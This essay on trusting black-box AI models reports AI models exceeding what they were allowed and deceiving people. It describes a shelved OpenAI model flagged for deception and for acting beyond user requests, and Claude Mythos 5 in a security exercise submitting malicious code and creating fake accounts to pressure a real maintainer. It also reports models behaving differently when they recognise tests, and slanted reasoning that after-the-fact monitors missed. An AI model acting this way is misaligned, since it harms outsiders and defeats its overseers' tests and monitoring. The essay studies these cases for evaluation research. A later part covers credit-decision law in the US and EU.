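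The capability index barely reflects this difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of the weight to not guessing and 10% to knowing the answers. If the index counts 100 minus the guessing rate, cutting the rate from 59% to 4% would add less than three points. Scores also depend on which tests the index includes. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave both Google's new model and GPT-6 Astra a score of 53, and attributed Google's gain partly to fewer hallucinations. A month later, on a new version of the index, Google's model scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

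### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one about staying within authorised limits and the other about reporting what it had done.

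OpenAI used these tests as minimum thresholds. Under a weighted sum like Steinle's, a gain in coding or science could have offset the extra deception. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, presumably because it met the standard, but it also had the 59% guessing rate. A model can evidently pass a test of honesty about its own actions and still guess at facts.

Shelving the model was fairly easy to justify, because a model that deceives people in a test has shown that it can. It is harder to know what to conclude when a model passes.

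### When a model recognises a test

A sepsis model receives the same kind of record in a test as on a ward, but a language model also receives surrounding text, which may reveal that it is being tested. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. This is a problem for definitions of trustworthiness based on behaviour, such as Shen's formula, because a test that the model can recognise may not represent the data it will receive in use.

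The problem has grown as models have become more capable. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognizing when it was in a test. This made it hard for Anthropic's researchers to tell whether the model behaved well in general or only when it suspected that someone was watching.

An incident in July 2026 let researchers study this in detail. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and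 created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The model had written that the maintainer, a real person, was part of the simulation.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run from just before the attack, with simulated tools, to find out how much that mistake explained. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. It still attacked in three of 25 runs when the researchers also added a section headed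 "DO NOT ATTACK".

This is a problem for any test that consists of asking a model what it would do. A hospital might get 100 sensible answers about patient privacy and still not know how the model would handle patients' records many hours into a difficult task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos, Opus and Fable are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

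| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
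| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

These percentages depend heavily on the test. When Anthropic recreated a different incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with 1% or less here. The figures do not contradict each other, because the two tests counted different actions, but a buyer who saw only one test would have a very different impression of the models from a buyer who saw only the other.

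The two zeros in the table also deserve different amounts of trust. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mainly gave the right reason, but it may have done so because it recognised the test. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or only better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. In an earlier audit of other incidents, Anthropic had attributed some of the improvement in its newer models to changes in training, citing an experiment in which more alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

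Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs could be much weaker evidence if the model recognised some of them as tests. If the runs were a random sample of real use, they would rule out an attack rate above 1% with 95% confidence, just like 300 correct doses. But if the model never attacks when it recognises a test, only the runs it didn't recognise provide evidence about what it does when it suspects nothing.

| Share of the 300 runs it recognises | Runs that provide evidence | Highest attack rate not ruled out when it suspects nothing |
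|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 150 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Even the first row is too favourable, because the 300 runs were not independent: each of 100 exercises was run three times. More runs would help little if the model recognised nearly all of them.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may attack after concluding that nobody real is involved. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the replies from its tools were fabricated, so the 32% may overstate how often it would attack a real person. But Mythos 5 had also written that its target was simulated, and it was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that, in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use, one of its models showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a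 test as important evidence even if the model says the test is simulated. This seems right for a hospital, since a model that can mistake a real patient for a test case is dangerous even if it would not harm someone it knew was real.

### Reading what the model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people a partial understanding of a model without revealing what it computes. In the exercises above, two models had an attack rate of zero, but their written reasoning showed that one held back because of obstacles and the other because an attack was wrong.

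The written reasoning often leaves out what matters most. In the replays of the July incident, models mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model. The reasoning can also be slanted. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

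Slanted reasoning can mislead the people and programs that read it. In July, Anthropic said that in three other incidents Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It also tested new monitoring programs that read a model's reasoning after the event. In one incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The new monitors would have missed this because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

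### Reading the model's internal state

Examining the network itself can also give partial understanding. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which encode information about the text and about what the model may do next. People cannot read activations directly, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate them into words. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

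The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short description in English. The other tries to reconstruct the activation's numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry much of the information in the activation.

In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 was treating its situation as a test but had not said so in its answers or its written reasoning. The researchers checked the findings with independent methods, including other techniques for reading activations. They also tried the descriptions on a model they had deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents given the descriptions investigated that model more successfully than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

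That last check is the most useful, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. It also partly answers Durán and Jongsma's objection that a program that explains a black box is itself an algorithm that we need a reason to trust. Here the reason is a record of finding known flaws, which is the kind of evidence they would accept for dose-AI. But planted flaws may be easier to find than unintended ones. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions, so a description could carry the right information in words that mislead a human reader.

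Anthropic now uses readings of a model's internal activations to estimate how often the model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator examines each audit transcript with tools for reading activations, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the suspicion to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

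Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 transcripts, all of them among the 570 in which it did not act on a suspicion. Its rate of misbehaviour in those 570 would be about 1.8%, a small correction from 1%. The true correction could be much larger if the model recognised mainly the exercises that offered the most serious opportunities for harm, because the 570 would provide little evidence of how it behaves when it could do serious harm.

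### How much weight internal evidence can bear

People who want internal evidence before they trust a language model can cite the audit of Opus 4.6. It found unspoken suspicions of being tested, which ordinary tests could not have revealed. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will repeat the error. To get this evidence, an auditor needs to find out only whether the model treated the situation as real, which does not require following the whole computation.

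The opposing view is that these readings are still too uncertain to decide much. In Anthropic's September audit, they only "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state. The firmer findings came from experiments on behaviour. Researchers changed the evidence the model saw, and it kept attacking until they made the evidence unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model the replies it had received from outside systems, one reply at a time, and the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

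None of these experiments required looking inside the model, so someone who defines trustworthiness by behaviour could claim them as a success. But the researchers designed them after the incident, when they knew what to look for. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It says that building tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

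For now, internal evidence is more useful for casting doubt on a test than for replacing it. If the readings show that a model acted on a suspicion that it was being tested, an auditor has good reason to discount the result, but if they show nothing, the method may have missed such a suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The company's argument that its models are safe enough to use combines the alignment assessment with experience of earlier models, an analysis of how training might have gone wrong, and safeguards meant to limit the harm if the assessment is mistaken.

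Safeguards of this kind can work even when nobody knows what the model will do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Mythos model appeared only after a 24-hour review, when Anthropic's staff were already using it under monitoring. It recommends relying less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, monitoring and repeated authorisation. A hospital could begin by letting a language model draft discharge letters that it cannot send, and count how often doctors have to correct them. It could then grant further permissions one at a time, with a new contract for each.

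## What laws and regulators require of a model nobody can explain

An organisation can write its own trust contract for a black box and test the model against it, but the law may add other terms. Some laws entitle a person to reasons for a decision, however accurate the model is. Other rules require a developer to show that the model works, but don't require anyone to understand how it works. Several of these rules are binding, unlike the NIST and EU lists of characteristics.

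### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, adds in its official interpretation that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

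The law demands little detail in the reasons a lender gives an applicant. A lender can cite "length of residence" without saying how many years would have been enough. The law is stricter about accuracy. Under an appendix to Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, a lender may not tick the closest reason on a standard form if it used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

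The CFPB has changed its position on complex models more than once. In 2020 it wrote that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" that could be compatible with AI, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022). It was stricter in *Circular 2022-03* (2022), which says a lender cannot use as an excuse that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a footnote, it added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It later issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), about lenders that use AI together with the standard forms.

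The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page dates the first withdrawal to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. But the circulars only explained duties under ECOA and Regulation B, and those duties remain, so a lender using a black-box model still has to give accurate reasons. It is less clear whether the CFPB would now take action against a lender whose reasons were only approximate.

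The agency could also reverse its position again. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One, in effect since 21 July, eliminated the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful if it harmed one group more than another, even unintentionally. Federal regulators therefore have less reason to examine statistics on how a black box treats different groups, but refused applicants still have a right to reasons. Many states still allow claims based on unequal effects. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule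 Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender over issues including its use of AI models.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

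An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court calls CK. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information the firm sent her showed a very good credit standing. The firm told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

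An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again. The new court's expert thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value the firm gave each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

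The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its purpose is to let her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The firm must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. For instance, the firm might tell her that she would have passed if she had moved house less often.

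The judges did not require a model that people can follow from start to finish. But the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation, however plausible, that does not match how Dun & Bradstreet reached the result. The firm also had to explain why the result it sent CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

A firm that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the person requesting access may see. The CJEU held that an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

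A company might not avoid these duties by having an employee approve the computer's decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling in which the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The rules could still change. In July 2026, Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was awaiting final approval.

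### The FDA's credibility framework

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes a test based mainly on performance. It applies to companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery, and the FDA has separate guidance for medical devices, which can include diagnostic software.

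The FDA defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular "context of use", based on evidence that the company has collected. The context of use is the model's exact role in answering a question, so it works much like a trust contract. The framework has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
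3. Assess the model risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, including tests on data that the developers did not use to build the model.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in hospital. The company now wants a model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone would decide, and a mistake could be fatal, so the model risk is high. In another example, a model uses images to check that every vial of an injectable drug contains the right amount. An error would also be serious, but staff measure a sample from each batch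 as well. This lowers the model's influence, so the model risk is medium.

A riskier model has to meet stricter performance targets, and the company has to document it in more detail. The FDA accepts that people may struggle to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it wants the company to describe the model's inputs, structure, training data and limitations, and to say why it chose that kind of model. It does not ask for a reason for each prediction. Every performance figure needs a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

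If the evidence falls short at step 7, the company can abandon the model, test it more rigorously, change it, add safeguards, or reduce its influence by using other evidence too. In the first example, the company could also require a doctor to assess each person before they go home. Where a model stays in use, as in drug manufacturing, the company should keep monitoring its performance.

A black box could pass all seven steps, and the FDA does not endorse any particular type of model. The first three steps are based on ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models, and computational reliabilism also grew out of work on simulations. The framework is not binding, and even a final version would only make recommendations. It was still a draft in June 2026, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and in July, according to a US government listing of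 the FDA's guidance.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both accuracy and transparency. It treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and developers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or requires a model that people can follow. A developer might therefore argue that good documentation and an explanation tool make a black box transparent enough, but no court has yet decided this under Article 13.

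Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system's output has significantly harmed them can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, this right covers decisions that a person makes using the output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

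Most of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 under *Article 113*, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 15, for uses such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

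Article 86 may have little effect yet, despite its earlier date. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the main requirements begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that. For credit scoring, the cut-off is 2 December 2027. Read literally, the exemption covers Article 86 too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For now, a refused applicant would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

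### A lender with a more accurate black box

The lender discussed earlier has a black box that wrongly refuses 500 of every 10,000 applicants and a scorecard that wrongly refuses 1,000. Suppose that both models also refuse the 1,000 applicants who would default, and that no other interpretable model does better than the scorecard.

The FDA has no authority over lenders, but its steps show how a lender could gather evidence that a personal loan model performs well. The question is which applicants will default within two years. The context of use is deciding every application from the model's output alone. The model's influence is therefore high, and a wrong refusal could leave someone unable to replace the car they need for work, so the lender should set strict targets and test the model on applicants from a later year.

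That test is incomplete because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To estimate this, it could lend to a random 150 of the 1,500 people the black box refuses. If 50 repaid, it would estimate that the black box wrongly refuses 500 people, give or take about 110. Getting this estimate would be expensive because the other 100 loans would default.

Good results would not settle what the lender owes the people it refuses.

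| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| May the lender use the black box? | Yes, if it can give accurate reasons | Yes, if the GDPR allows the automated decision and applicants can have a person review it |
| What can a refused applicant get? | The principal reasons | An explanation of how the lender used their data |
| How much detail is necessary? | Naming the factors is enough | Enough to understand and contest the decision |
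| Does better accuracy excuse missing reasons? | No | No |

A lender that cannot give reasons for a black-box model's decisions may therefore have to use the scorecard, even though it wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 500 more than the black-box model. Those 1,000 people would receive accurate explanations of wrong decisions. The extra refusals do not excuse the lender from giving reasons, because the law does not let it weigh one applicant's right to reasons against another's chance of a loan.

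### Whether post-hoc reasons are enough

With a scorecard, the lender can read the reasons for a refusal from the points. With the black box, it needs a separate method to find them, and that method can misdescribe the model. Neither US nor EU law bans such post-hoc explanations, but both require them to be accurate. If a method names the wrong principal reason in 5% of cases, 75 of the 1,500 people the black box refuses would receive a false reason. A 95% success rate might be good evidence of performance, but each of those 75 people was still entitled to a true reason.

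The lender can avoid some of this problem by running the black box again with different data. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and an applicant with two missed payments has a predicted risk of 30%. If removing the missed payments from the record lowers the risk to 12%, those payments made the difference between refusal and approval. This tests the black box directly, so the result doesn't depend on a second model that might be wrong. It is also close to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested.

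This method works less well when factors overlap. Suppose the black box predicts a risk of 30% for anyone with missed payments, a high card balance or both, and 10% for anyone with neither. If an applicant has both, changing only one leaves the risk at 30%, so a lender that tested each factor separately would conclude that neither mattered. Changing both would reveal the reason, but a model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs to try, and a reason could involve more than two inputs.

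The lender also has to choose which reasons to give. If either a higher income or fewer missed payments would have got the applicant the loan, both explanations are true, and the lender might prefer to give the less embarrassing one. Giving only one could break the US rule if both were principal reasons.

Post-hoc reasons can probably satisfy both sets of rules if the lender checks them against the black box. But some refusals may have no short explanation. If the result changes only when 40 inputs change together, a notice listing four of them does not describe how the model reached its decision. The CFPB's withdrawn footnote still describes the lender's problem correctly in such cases.

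### A duty to one person and evidence for a regulator

CK needed to know why she was refused a phone contract. A regulator needs to know how a model behaves across all applicants, but even excellent evidence of that from 10,000 people would not have told her whether the firm had used a wrong address or an unlawful factor in her case. Specific reasons could have told her this and helped her decide whether to sue.

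Accurate reasons for a model's decisions are poor evidence that the model works. For example, a lender could refuse everyone who has lived at the same address for less than ten years and give "length of residence" as the reason. That reason would be accurate, but the lender would turn away many people who would have repaid.

The regulator and the applicant also need different information. The formula the Vienna expert asked for would help a regulator test Dun & Bradstreet's scores, but the CJEU held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation for CK. A regulator can also examine trade secrets and other customers' data, which CK may have no right to see.

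Applicants usually cannot tell whether the reasons they receive are true, so they still depend on regulators. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the firm's information contradicted the refusal. If the lender in the example sent false reasons to 75 of 1,500 people, most of those 75 would probably never know. A regulator with access to the black box could check 100 of the notices at random, and would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one false reason.
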